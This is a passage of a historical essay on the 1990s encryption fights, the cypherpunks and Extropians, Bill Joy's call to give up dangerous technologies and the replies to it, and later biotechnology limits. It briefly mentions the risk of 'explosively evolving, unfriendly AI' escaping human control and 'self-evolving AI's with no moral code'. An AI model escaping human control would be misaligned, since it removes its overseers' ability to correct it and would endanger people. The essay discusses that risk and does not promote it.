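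2. When two people start a secure call, their devices agree on a new session key, K, and encrypt the speech with it.
3. The chip also sends a "law enforcement block". This contains K encrypted with U, followed by N, and the chip encrypts the whole block with a family key, F, that all chips share. Denning wrote this as E[E[K; U] + N; F].
4. Police with a warrant record the call, decrypt the block with F and read the serial number.
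5. They take the warrant to both agencies, combine U1 and U2 to get U, use U to recover K, and use K to decrypt the conversation.

The government invited comments and received 320, two of them favourable. Critics asked why criminals would choose a system the government had announced it could read, and why anyone should trust a cipher whose design the NSA kept secret. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the White House adopted Clipper anyway on 4 February 1994, with the Treasury and the Commerce Department's standards institute holding the keys.

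Blaze then found a way around the escrow. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a valid law enforcement block, but it did not have the sender's key, so it could test only a 16-bit checksum. A random block passes that test about once in 65,536 tries. A user could therefore have a computer try random blocks until one passed, then talk to any other Clipper user while sending the police a useless block. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page.

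Kehl and colleagues call this the "final death blow", but Blaze thought, probably correctly, that Clipper would have failed anyway, because the database of keys was an attractive target and because Clipper required special hardware for something that software could do almost free. The government then proposed escrow in software, with private firms holding the keys, and offered easier exports in return. Companies, foreign governments and most cryptographers rejected that too.

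### Publishing the code

The cypherpunks, a group of programmers who had started an email list in 1992, also opposed Clipper. Eric Hughes, one of the founders, wrote in a 1993 manifesto that members would write privacy software and give it away, because "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down". They planned a boycott of AT&T and worked with new digital-rights groups, one of which collected more than 50,000 signatures on a petition against Clipper.

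Phil Zimmermann had used the same tactic before the list existed. In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added a clause to a crime bill urging communications companies to ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) describes a "race against time" to finish an encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), before such software became illegal. He released it free that year, so that a later ban would come too late. Congress dropped the clause, which only expressed the "sense of Congress" and would not have outlawed PGP even if it had passed. Copies of PGP had gone abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996.

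The export rules covered code on disks but not in books. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about a cryptography textbook with program code printed at the back. Officials replied that he could export the book, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. MIT Press then published the PGP code as a book. When version 5 appeared in 1997, activists bought the code in 12 printed volumes, took the 6,000 pages to Norway and scanned them into a computer. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* mentions that an illegal copy of the program was already on a Dutch server. The scanning made the foreign version lawful and made the rules look ridiculous, but people abroad could already get PGP without it.

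### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 to challenge the rules. The government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce a text to a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and had written Snuffle, a method for building an encryption system around a hash function, to show why. The State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish the program, his instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

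A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech under the First Amendment. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of code to mathematicians' use of equations. She objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, that applications referred to the President had no time limit, and that no court could review the result. The government argued that code is different because it makes a computer do something, but Fletcher answered that speech does not lose its protection because it is also useful.

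Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein use code to communicate, but argued that nearly everyone else wants encryption code to encrypt things, which makes exporting it more like shipping a machine. This seems a better description of most software than Fletcher's, and she did not really deny it. She stressed that her ruling was narrow, that much software is not expressive, and that she had no opinion on compiled programs, the form in which people use software.

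The court soon agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then changed the rules, the case went back to the district court, and Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue. The best-known judicial statement that code is speech is therefore not binding precedent, although another federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 2000.

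Between 1996 and 2000, the US government dropped most of its controls on encryption exports. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. In 1998 the administration let companies export 56-bit products without a licence, and on 16 September 1999 it announced an end to nearly all export restrictions on retail products. The final rules, issued in January 2000, also exempted published source code. The government still controlled sales to sanctioned countries and foreign governments.

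Pressure from business probably did more than the courts to persuade the White House to relax the controls. One study projected that they would cost American firms between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, and 258 members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax them. A survey in June 1999 found more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption about as good as the American products. The Bernstein ruling was still in force when the White House relaxed the controls and may have added pressure, but it protected one scientist's right to publish and did not cover the finished products that companies wanted to sell.

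### Cypherpunks who were also Extropians

Hal Finney is the clearest case of someone who belonged to both groups. He helped write PGP 2.0, and Zimmermann explained in a later note that he had left Finney out of the 1995 preface because American prosecutors could easily have reached Finney. Finney wrote about electronic cash for *Extropy* in 1993. Alcor froze his body in 2014, according to Prisco's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*. Nick Szabo published an essay in *Extropy* on "smart contracts", agreements that software enforces, and spoke about them at the Extropians' 2001 conference, according to CryptoCoinsNews. Wei Dai took part in the Extropians' list and in 1998 wrote a well-known proposal for digital money, which he began by saying that Tim May's ideas fascinated him.

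May was a retired Intel physicist who co-founded the cypherpunks' list (Epstein, 2018, *Tim May, Father of 'Crypto Anarchy,' Is Dead at 66*). He seems to have left the Extropians early. In June 1994 a cypherpunk called NetSurfer teased "Tim", almost certainly May, that the Extropians' list had become quieter since he left (NetSurfer, 1994, *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*). In a later comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More wrote that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin. Finney received the first Bitcoin payment, but nobody has established who invented Bitcoin.

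The Extropians and the cypherpunks shared members and a dislike of the state, but they hoped for different things from computer networks. More's boycotts needed networks that made everyone's record public, while the cypherpunks wanted to make people untraceable. May tried to combine the two by suggesting that people would build up reputations under false names. He also accepted that untraceable networks would help people trade stolen secrets, but did not think this was a reason to stop.

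### Can anyone contain a technology that copies itself cheaply?

The participants concluded that nobody could control a technology that anyone could copy. Zimmermann told Congress in 1996 that trying to stop encryption was "like trying to legislate the tides and the weather". The spread of PGP and the hundreds of foreign encryption suppliers support his claim. To stop people from using a program once it was public, officials would have had to find every copy.

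For years the controls kept strong encryption out of the products most people used, although they failed to keep it from people determined to get it. Some of the damage lasted for decades. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which by then took only hours to break. Kehl and colleagues think the controls were a mistake, but they also insist that victory was not "a foregone conclusion" and credit years of lobbying. That lobbying would hardly have mattered if encryption had been impossible to control.

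The lesson also depends on what people are copying. AT&T's first encrypted telephone was a physical product from a single company, and the government removed it from the market by buying the phones. Nuclear material is much harder to obtain. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, but a state that wants one needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and difficult to hide. Advanced computer chips are similar because very few factories can make them, and those factories depend on equipment from very few suppliers. This is why some present-day restrictions on AI concentrate on chips. Export controls on chips leak too, but a smuggled chip can't be copied and distributed worldwide the way a smuggled program can.

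The claim that a technology cannot be contained is also easily confused with the claim that it should not be. For encryption, the second claim has some support. Blaze pointed out that American police reported 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, met encryption in six of them and still got what they needed every time. These figures leave out foreign intelligence, the main reason for the export controls, and predate the spread of strong encryption on smartphones. Still, the disaster officials had predicted did not happen. With a more dangerous technology, easy copying would be a reason to worry about the first release, since nobody could undo it. By publishing PGP before Congress could act, Zimmermann took the decision away from everyone else, including later voters. That worked out well for encryption, but it is hard to reconcile with Popper's principle, which More adopted in 1998, that societies should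 keep their mistakes reversible.

### From encryption to a general theory

Other writers explained the dispute through a theory of history. In *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*, Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994) described three waves of civilisation, based on farming, mass industry and knowledge. They wrote for the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a think tank close to Newt Gingrich. They accepted that in the industrial age it "might make sense" for the government to put a Clipper chip in every computer, because knowledge was scarce and officials could claim to have more of it. In the new age, they argued, society had become too complex for any central bureaucracy to manage.

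This is Hayek's argument, except that Dyson and colleagues granted that planners might once have known enough. They wanted a government perhaps half the size, though it would be very busy at first, defining property rights and replacing telecommunications regulation with antitrust law. The details were less impressive. Dyson and colleagues praised competition, yet called it "socially elitist" to make cable and telephone companies compete instead of letting them combine their networks. They also complained that price limits had cost cable operators "an estimated $___ billion", leaving the number blank in the published text.

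John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, went further in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He wrote it in February 1996, when Clinton signed a law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Barlow told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He argued that their legal concepts were based on matter and that cyberspace contained none, although it ran on physical cables and servers, and police could arrest its users. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions as unconstitutional the following year, so a government whose authority Barlow had rejected protected his freedom.

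Virginia Postrel, the editor of *Reason*, made the most careful version of the wider case against control in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She divided people into dynamists, who welcome an open-ended future that emerges from trial and error, and stasists, who do not. Stasists are either reactionaries, who want to keep or restore a stable way of life, or technocrats, who accept change as long as somebody is in charge of it. The division cut across left and right, as FM-2030's had. Her argument did not depend on immortality or a Singularity, so readers with no interest in transhumanism could accept it.

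Postrel wanted general rules that let people act on their own knowledge, make binding commitments and criticise one another, with room for smaller groups to set stricter rules for themselves. This is a reasonable account of how people learn, but "technocrat" covers both someone who wants to plan an industry and someone who wants a factory to test a chemical before selling it, and most people favour control in some cases and freedom in others. A person who fought Clipper might also want a law against companies collecting personal data, and would then count as a dynamist on encryption and a technocrat on data collection. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, argued in a 2024 talk published by Signal that privacy advocates cannot simply repeat the campaign of the 1990s, because much of today's surveillance is commercial.

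### The Californian Ideology

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists in London, wrote the main criticism of this outlook, *The Californian Ideology* (1995), for the magazine *Mute*. They argued that Silicon Valley had combined the personal freedom of the hippies with free-market economics, and that only "a nearly universal belief in technological determinism" held the two together (quoted in Barcan's notes, *Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron*). In *The Regulation of Liberty*, Barbrook later described the ideology as the belief that national governments cannot control computer networks. Someone who believes this can oppose regulation without showing that it would be harmful, because they expect it to fail.

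Barbrook and Cameron's most damaging point was that entrepreneurs had built, often brilliantly, on publicly funded work and then described the result as the work of free individuals. The Pentagon and the universities had paid for the early Internet, military contracts had supported the computer industry, and California itself depended on public irrigation, roads and colleges. Barbrook and Cameron wanted governments, companies and amateurs to develop networks together, and pointed to Minitel, the French state's online service, which had millions of users before most people had heard of the Internet. They also attacked the Californians' admiration for Thomas Jefferson, whose freedom had rested on slavery, and argued that high-tech libertarianism would leave poor and black Americans behind.

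Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, replied in *Mute* that the essay showed "a profound ignorance of economics", and blamed high taxes and state telephone monopolies for Europe's slow start online. Gary Kamiya of *Salon* accepted the main points but rejected the charge of racism as "ludicrous", according to Wikipedia's *The Californian Ideology*. The architectural historian Kazys Varnelis later agreed with Barbrook and Cameron about defence funding, and added that the region's growth had also relied on exploiting poor immigrants. Rossetto had the stronger argument about Minitel, which the Internet soon overtook. But he did not refute the point about public money, since the Internet had itself begun as a government project.

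The funding history undermines the idea that useful technology appears by itself whenever the state keeps out of the way. Diffie and Hellman did their work on encryption with a grant from the National Science Foundation, as did the inventors of RSA, while intelligence officials in the same government were trying to discourage such research. The history does not show that governments should restrict what they have paid for, or that they would do it well, and the L5 Society had wanted government funding without the rules.

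## Bill Joy's call to give up three technologies and the replies, 2000–2001

The cypherpunks were glad that nobody could recall a program once people had copied it, but this frightened Bill Joy. Joy had led the design of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that became a standard in universities, and had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In April 2000 *Wired* ran his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" on its cover. He warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could make humans extinct. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up overly dangerous technologies by no longer pursuing the knowledge behind them.

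### Joy's argument

Joy had tried out the argument in a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, Joy (2000) accepted that the new technologies might end much disease and poverty, then compared them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Those weapons had often required huge plants, such as uranium-processing plants, or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people had. The new technologies, he argued, would be small, portable and within reach of small groups. In the essay he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", a phrase Dixon (2000) quoted in *Manifest Technology* for a New Jersey newspaper.

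Self-replication made this worse. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy told Walker that a bomb made in a factory still needs someone to set it off, whereas a person with flu passes on something that makes more of itself. One release could therefore do harm far beyond the original act. He also expected work in biology and nanotechnology to move from the laboratory to the computer, lowering the barriers to entry until almost anyone could take part. He thought attackers had the advantage because a defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones.

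The risk that someone will release a deadly replicator depends heavily on how many people can. Suppose, for illustration, that ten governments have the ability, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in any year. The chance of fifty years without a release is about 95 per cent. With a thousand groups at the same odds, it is below 1 per cent. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, missed this when he wrote, in the exchange *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, that the ratio of good to evil uses follows the ratio of good to evil people, which stays roughly constant. Even if the share of evil people stays constant, the danger grows as each of them becomes able to do more damage.

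Joy was vague about the remedy. He wanted people to agree "as a species" on what to give up, inspections to verify that laboratories and companies complied, and scientists to refuse dangerous work under a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. But he never listed the research he would stop, and his critics generally took him to mean entire fields. He told Walker that the institutions for making such decisions did not exist yet. When Joel Garreau of the *Washington Post* asked how he personally would stop the process, Joy started to answer and then gave up, saying "I'm trailing off here."

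### More's two objections

More told the Extropians' list on 14 March that he had not yet read the essay. His reply, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), is dated 7 May, and he announced it to the press eleven days later. He complained that Joy had ignored twelve years of work by people who had thought about these dangers, and then made two objections. The first was that relinquishment could not work:

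1. Relinquishment succeeds only if every government, company and hidden group takes part.
2. They won't all take part, because the technologies offer enormous material benefits and military power. The world failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although those are frightening and fairly easy to detect.
3. Relinquishment will therefore be partial. Responsible people will comply and malicious people won't, so it amounts to unilateral disarmament.
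4. Only people with the most advanced knowledge can defend themselves against attacks and accidents that start elsewhere.
5. Open societies should therefore develop the technologies faster, and work on defences as they go.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The malicious groups exist whether or not anyone else gives up the technology. If the responsible majority stops, its accidents stop too, so the total danger rises only if that majority would have used its knowledge to protect everyone. Joy thought it could not protect everyone against engineered diseases. Max More did not really answer him, because he set genetic engineering aside as "an insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and AI. That was an odd omission, since biology was the most advanced of the three fields.

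Max More granted that people had to keep working on the danger of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI" and think more about how to limit it. But he rejected preventing AI, and suggested that humanity copy Microsoft's business strategy of "embrace and extend". People should absorb computers into their bodies and organisations, so that machines would become part of them rather than a rival species. He argued that the faster they did so, the smaller the risk that a machine would escape human control. This is plausible if machines improve gradually, but an AI that evolved explosively would improve faster than people could absorb it.

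More's other objection was that relinquishment is unethical. He compared Joy to Pascal, who argued that believers in God give up little and may win eternity in heaven. More agreed that relinquishment would be right if it drastically cut the risk of extinction and people lost little by it, but he thought it met neither condition. He put the chance of global relinquishment succeeding at "practically zero", and he thought the loss would be enormous, because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the technologies could cure. He described ageing and death as already a "serial extinction of humanity", one person at a time. He later made the losses from restricting technology central to a general rule, the proactionary principle.

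In 2000 about 50 million people died, a little under 1 per cent of the world's population. Even if the new technologies would have abolished death, a year's delay would save as many lives, on average, as it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about one percentage point. That calculation counts only people already alive, and anyone who also counts future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. The harm of delay is real, but it doesn't settle the matter unless More was also right that delay would remove almost none of the danger.

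More also argued that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". He valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits, and quoted Nietzsche in support. A person may reasonably risk their own life for such things, but More was proposing to risk everyone's, including the lives of people who would be content merely to survive. The defence of self-experimentation in his Extropian Principles doesn't justify imposing risks on others.

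### Fine-grained relinquishment

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's optimistic forecasts had helped to alarm Joy, and Kurzweil often defended him against people who thought the dangers were science fiction. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected only to Joy's remedy, asking how broadly people should give up technology. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with home-made bombs, wanted to abandon all modern technology, while Joy, as Kurzweil read him, wanted to abandon whole fields. Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which people would give up only particular dangerous designs.

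Kurzweil thought a ban on all nanotechnology was hopeless because nanotechnology was the natural result of making things smaller, and countless teams were working towards it for different reasons. He argued that a ban would push the work underground, where terrorists would "have a monopoly on deadly expertise". This is hard to reconcile with Kaczynski's claim, which Kurzweil quoted and endorsed, that technology is a single system in which advanced medicine depends on progress in many sciences and on a rich society to pay for it. If so, a few outlaws could hardly continue nanotechnology after everyone else had stopped. The underground argument works better for biology, where much of the knowledge and equipment was already in ordinary laboratories.

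Nanotechnologists had been working on narrower restrictions before Joy wrote. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). People called this the grey goo problem. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute held a workshop in Monterey to draft safety guidelines. Drexler and Christine Peterson, who had lobbied against the Moon Treaty twenty years earlier, took part. The central rule was that nobody should build a replicator able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

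Engineers could follow the rule in several ways. Drexler suggested machines that quickly stop working without an ingredient rare in nature. Merkle designed a "broadcast architecture", in which the replicating machines carry no instructions and a central computer sends each step to all of them at once. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle list three advantages: the replicating part can be smaller and simpler, its operators can quickly switch it to a new product, and a machine cut off from the computer can do nothing. Kurzweil pointed out that natural organisms can't work this way, because each cell carries its own DNA, so nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect.

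These precautions guard well against accidents but, as More acknowledged, not against someone who deliberately builds a dangerous replicator without them. Drexler later moved away from free-roaming replicators altogether. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, he favoured desktop factories whose parts, once removed, would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". Foresight then turned to who would control the factories.

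More and Kurzweil also disagreed about enforcement, although More cited Kurzweil as an ally. More accepted fine-grained relinquishment where it was voluntary and a safer route existed. Kurzweil also wanted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, which he recognised reopened the dispute over encryption. Narrow bans can need as much monitoring as broad ones, since an inspector looking for one forbidden design has to examine many permitted ones.

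Kurzweil offered the computer virus as a hopeful precedent. Experts had once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but by his estimate an "immune system" of defences had kept the damage to far less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computing. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill people by saying that this strengthened his case, because people would defend themselves far more vigorously against something lethal. They no doubt would, but programmers learned to stop computer viruses by suffering thousands of infections and repairing the damage, and nobody could learn that way from a replicator that killed most people on its first release.

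### The Extropians' list divides

List members had begun to discuss the essay in March. Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, called it thoughtful and "quite anti-extropian", and predicted that most people would share Joy's wish to prevent the end of humanity. Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, was sad to find "pretty standard Luddite stuff" in the heart of Silicon Valley.

Hal Finney wrote the longest criticism. He thought the essay one-sided because Joy described the dangers of technology but said nothing about the poor people who would die if growth stopped, or about the risks of the universal monitoring that relinquishment would require. Finney also insisted on considering how likely a disaster was, as well as how bad it would be. Many clever people, himself included, had feared that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, and almost nothing had happened.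 His example was a fair warning against mistaking vivid scenarios for likely ones, but a false alarm about one danger is weak evidence about another. The millennium also passed quietly partly because companies and governments had spent years repairing their software.

The economist Robin Hanson compared Joy to a "grumpy grandpa" who disinherits his grandson for being too different. He thought Joy's real fear was that our robotic descendants would not be human, and replied that our distant ancestors might not have approved of us either. Another member said "the end of humanity" could mean either a plague or grey goo that killed everyone, which Extropians would oppose, or people gradually becoming something else, which they could accept. He added that Hans Moravec went further and would not mind if robots replaced humans altogether. The member himself suspected that resistance to this was "mindless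 genetic programming".

Others sided partly with Joy. A member who used the name Zero Powers called himself "as pro-way-out-tech as anybody on this list" but doubted Drexler's proposed defences. He understood Kurzweil to put the chance of avoiding extinction at 50 per cent, and he wanted more convincing before he would "vote to flip that coin". Robert Bradbury answered that slowing down would also mean more deaths, since hunger alone killed a jumbo jet's worth of people every hour. He put the chance of survival at 80 to 90 per cent and worried most about "self-evolving AI's with no moral code". Bradbury meant to be reassuring, but his estimate implies a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, which is very high. On the arithmetic above, that risk would justify ten years of delay if the delay removed it.

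Ken Clements was pleased for a different reason, because a famous engineer had told the public that the technology was real. Among the cypherpunks' friends, Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, urged readers to take seriously a man with "reputation capital to burn." Nobody in these exchanges asked for a ban, so the Extropians disagreed about how great the danger was but hardly at all about relinquishment. Eliezer Yudkowsky later described Joy's threats as "more or less real" and his remedies as unworkable.

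### Have bans worked?

More cited the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that they don't. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. When More wrote, eight did, and today nine do. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Some new countries got the bomb despite treaties and export controls, but these measures, together with alliances and diplomatic pressure, probably prevented many others from getting it. More required universal compliance, a standard that no law against murder could meet. By the invented figures above, holding the number of dangerous groups at ten instead of a thousand makes an enormous difference, even though some remain.

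*A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) made a related point about nuclear power. In the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a reactor in every home. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then slowed the industry "to a crawl", without a species-wide agreement. Brown and Duguid saw the same happening to genetically modified food, where protests had led Monsanto to suspend work on sterile seeds. The two, who both worked with Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, concluded that Joy and the enthusiasts had both ignored the role of society. They were less perceptive about AI, which they expected to remain harmless for a long time because they believed machines could not learn in any significant way.

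The nuclear comparison still favours More in one respect. Joy feared these technologies partly because knowledge alone could be enough to use them, which also makes them hard to ban. Inspectors can search for bomb material, but they have much less to look for if knowledge alone is enough to make a plague.

Biological weapons are therefore a closer test, and Joy cited the American decision to abandon them as a model. *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (Meselson, 2001), by a Harvard biologist, reports that by the end of the Second World War the American programme at Fort Detrick in Maryland had 250 buildings and about 3,400 staff. That scale suggests that knowledge alone was not yet enough to develop such weapons. President Nixon renounced them unconditionally in November 1969. Officials had realised that the United States was pioneering a technology that was hard to create but fairly easy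 to copy, so its research would one day let many weaker states threaten it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing or keeping such weapons, followed in 1972.

The treaty had no inspectors, no budget and no penalties, and the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale. Former Soviet officials said they had believed the American renunciation was a hoax. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a plant in Kazakhstan with ten 20,000-litre fermenters, ready to make anthrax bombs on short notice. More's second and third steps fit this history well, since one side disarmed and the other cheated. But the disaster he predicted from partial relinquishment did not follow. Nuclear deterrence may explain why, and so may general disgust at using disease as a weapon, which Meselson thought had kept such attacks rare.

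Cheating is easy partly because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons. The treaty bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector often has to judge intent, as *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains. Negotiators spent six and a half years drafting rules for checking compliance. *The biomedical community and the biological and toxin weapons convention* (Whitby and Dando, 2001) reported that in the summer of 2001 the United States was the only negotiating country to reject the text, arguing that the checks would not work. Some drug-industry associations had also opposed random visits to their plants. Agreement failed because a powerful government and some companies chose not to accept inspection, which does not show that agreement was impossible. The treaty is also much narrower than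 what Joy seemed to want. It forbids making weapons but leaves the science legal, so where it has succeeded, it supports Kurzweil's position.

The best-known case of scientists restricting themselves is the pause on recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms that became practical around 1972. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and they largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments needed safer laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Drexler's machines that depend on a rare ingredient use the same idea as the weakened bacteria. American authorities adopted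 similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

Asilomar shows that researchers will sometimes hold back from a promising technology. But the pause lasted only months, covered a few kinds of experiment, and relied on the cooperation of a fairly small, publicly funded profession. The scientists were also deciding about work they could already do, which is why Lewis (2009), in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, proposed considering a similar conference for nanotechnology once self-replicating machines were imminent. Joy wanted a permanent restriction, adopted decades in advance and binding on everybody, and Asilomar provides little evidence about whether that could work.

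### Does a race justify speed?

More and Yudkowsky both reasoned that since development was hard to stop, it should go quickly. In *Questions for Kurzweil and Joy*, written for a radio programme, Yudkowsky (2000) suggested that you can't commit never to develop a technology, only "not to develop it first". Since people could not avoid confronting greater-than-human intelligence, he asked whether they should do so "as fast as possible" to escape dangers that were avoidable, such as nuclear war. He also suspected that government controls would slow civilian uses more than military ones.

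The conclusion holds only if hurrying does not make the careful side much more dangerous. Suppose a careful country and a reckless one are working on the same technology, and the reckless one has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first. At a steady pace, the careful country has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 17.5 per cent. By hurrying, the careful country can raise its chance of finishing first to 80 per cent.

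| Careful country's pace | Chance it comes first | Its own risk if first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Hurried, with some care lost | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| Hurried, with much care lost | 80% | 20% | 22% |

Hurrying is right if it doubles the careful country's own risk to 10 per cent, but wrong if it raises that risk to 20 per cent, even though the careful country is still the safer of the two. The break-even point is about 14 per cent. More gave no estimate of how much care would be lost, and the calculation favours his argument by assuming that the rival does not speed up in response and that coming first ends the danger. The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

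Nixon's officials had concluded that leading in biological weapons made the country less safe, because others could copy its work. This problem is worse in the open societies More favoured, where scientists publish, though Bradbury was also right that a meeting like Asilomar depends on open discussion. Defensive research can also be dangerous. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, but he died before prosecutors could charge him, and some experts doubt the evidence.

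Joy's proposals later became narrower. According to the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT*, he suggested requiring companies that do risky research to insure against catastrophes, and giving scientific guilds the power to keep some knowledge secret. Even a libertarian might accept the insurance requirement, since it would make firms pay for the danger they create, but no insurer could pay out if humanity went extinct.

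In October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy, whose conversations had partly led to Joy's essay, wrote an article together. American officials had published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed some 50 million people. Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called this "extremely foolish". They wanted researchers to publish the useful findings, share the complete sequence only with scientists who met security conditions, and start a crash programme of defences against new viruses. Kurzweil was now asking for knowledge to be withheld, while Joy, who had called for giving up three technologies, was asking to withhold only one piece of knowledge. They admitted that it was too late to withhold this genome because it was already on the Internet.

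## Biotechnology bans and the proactionary principle, 2001–2006

While Bill Joy and his critics argued about technologies that mostly did not exist yet, politicians in Washington were restricting experiments biologists could already do. The first dispute was over embryonic stem cells. Extracting them destroys a human embryo about a week old. Because the cells can develop into almost any tissue, researchers hoped to use them to replace cells lost to diabetes, Parkinson's disease or a heart attack.

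### Stem cells and cloning

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund embryonic stem cell research only on cell lines that already existed. A line is a stock of cells that descend from one embryo and can keep dividing indefinitely. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), there were more than 60 such lines. The embryos had to be left over from fertility treatment and donated with informed consent and without payment. The government would not fund anything that involved destroying more embryos, creating embryos for research or cloning them.

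Bush limited federal funding but did not ban any experiment. Privately funded scientists could carry on as before, according to California Healthline's *Bush OKs Partial Federal Funding for Stem Cell Research*. Federal money also went to embryonic stem cell research for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*. But the federal government pays for much of America's basic medical research, and only about twenty of the eligible lines ever became available. In July 2006 Bush used the first veto of his presidency on a bill that would have funded work on newer lines. The limit lasted until Barack Obama removed it in March 2009 (Philbrick, *President George W. Bush's Announcement on Stem Cells, 9 August 2001*). While it was in place, California's voters approved $3 billion of state money for stem cell research.

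The House of Representatives wanted to go further on cloning. Scientists clone an animal by replacing the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell. Scottish researchers made Dolly the sheep this way in 1996, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Some scientists hoped to clone human embryos too, as a source of stem cells that a patient's immune system would not reject. On 31 July 2001 the House voted by 265 to 162 to ban both this and the cloning of babies. Johnson (2001), in *Human Cloning*, reports that offenders would have faced up to ten years in prison and a penalty of at least $1 million. The bill would also have banned importing products made from cloned embryos, including treatments that were legal in Britain. Members had first rejected a narrower bill that covered only the cloning of babies and would have expired after ten years. Supporters of the wider ban argued that nobody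 could enforce a partial one.

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, claimed without evidence to have produced a cloned baby. Two months later the House passed a similar ban by 241 to 155, according to *Cloning*, a summary of the legislation. The Senate passed neither bill.

In August 2004, a British licensing authority allowed a team at Newcastle to start cloning embryos for research. American law left privately funded scientists free to do the same, yet a group at Harvard spent more than two and a half years getting approval from eight boards and committees at five institutions. A single regulator that can approve experiments may hold research back less than many cautious committees do in a country without one.

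### The case for limits

Bush also named Leon Kass, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, to chair a new President's Council on Bioethics. Kass had once opposed even in vitro fertilisation. In his 1997 essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance", he argued that the disgust people feel at human cloning may express something true that they can't fully put into words. This argument is weak on its own, since people have often been disgusted by things that later generations accepted, including in vitro fertilisation.

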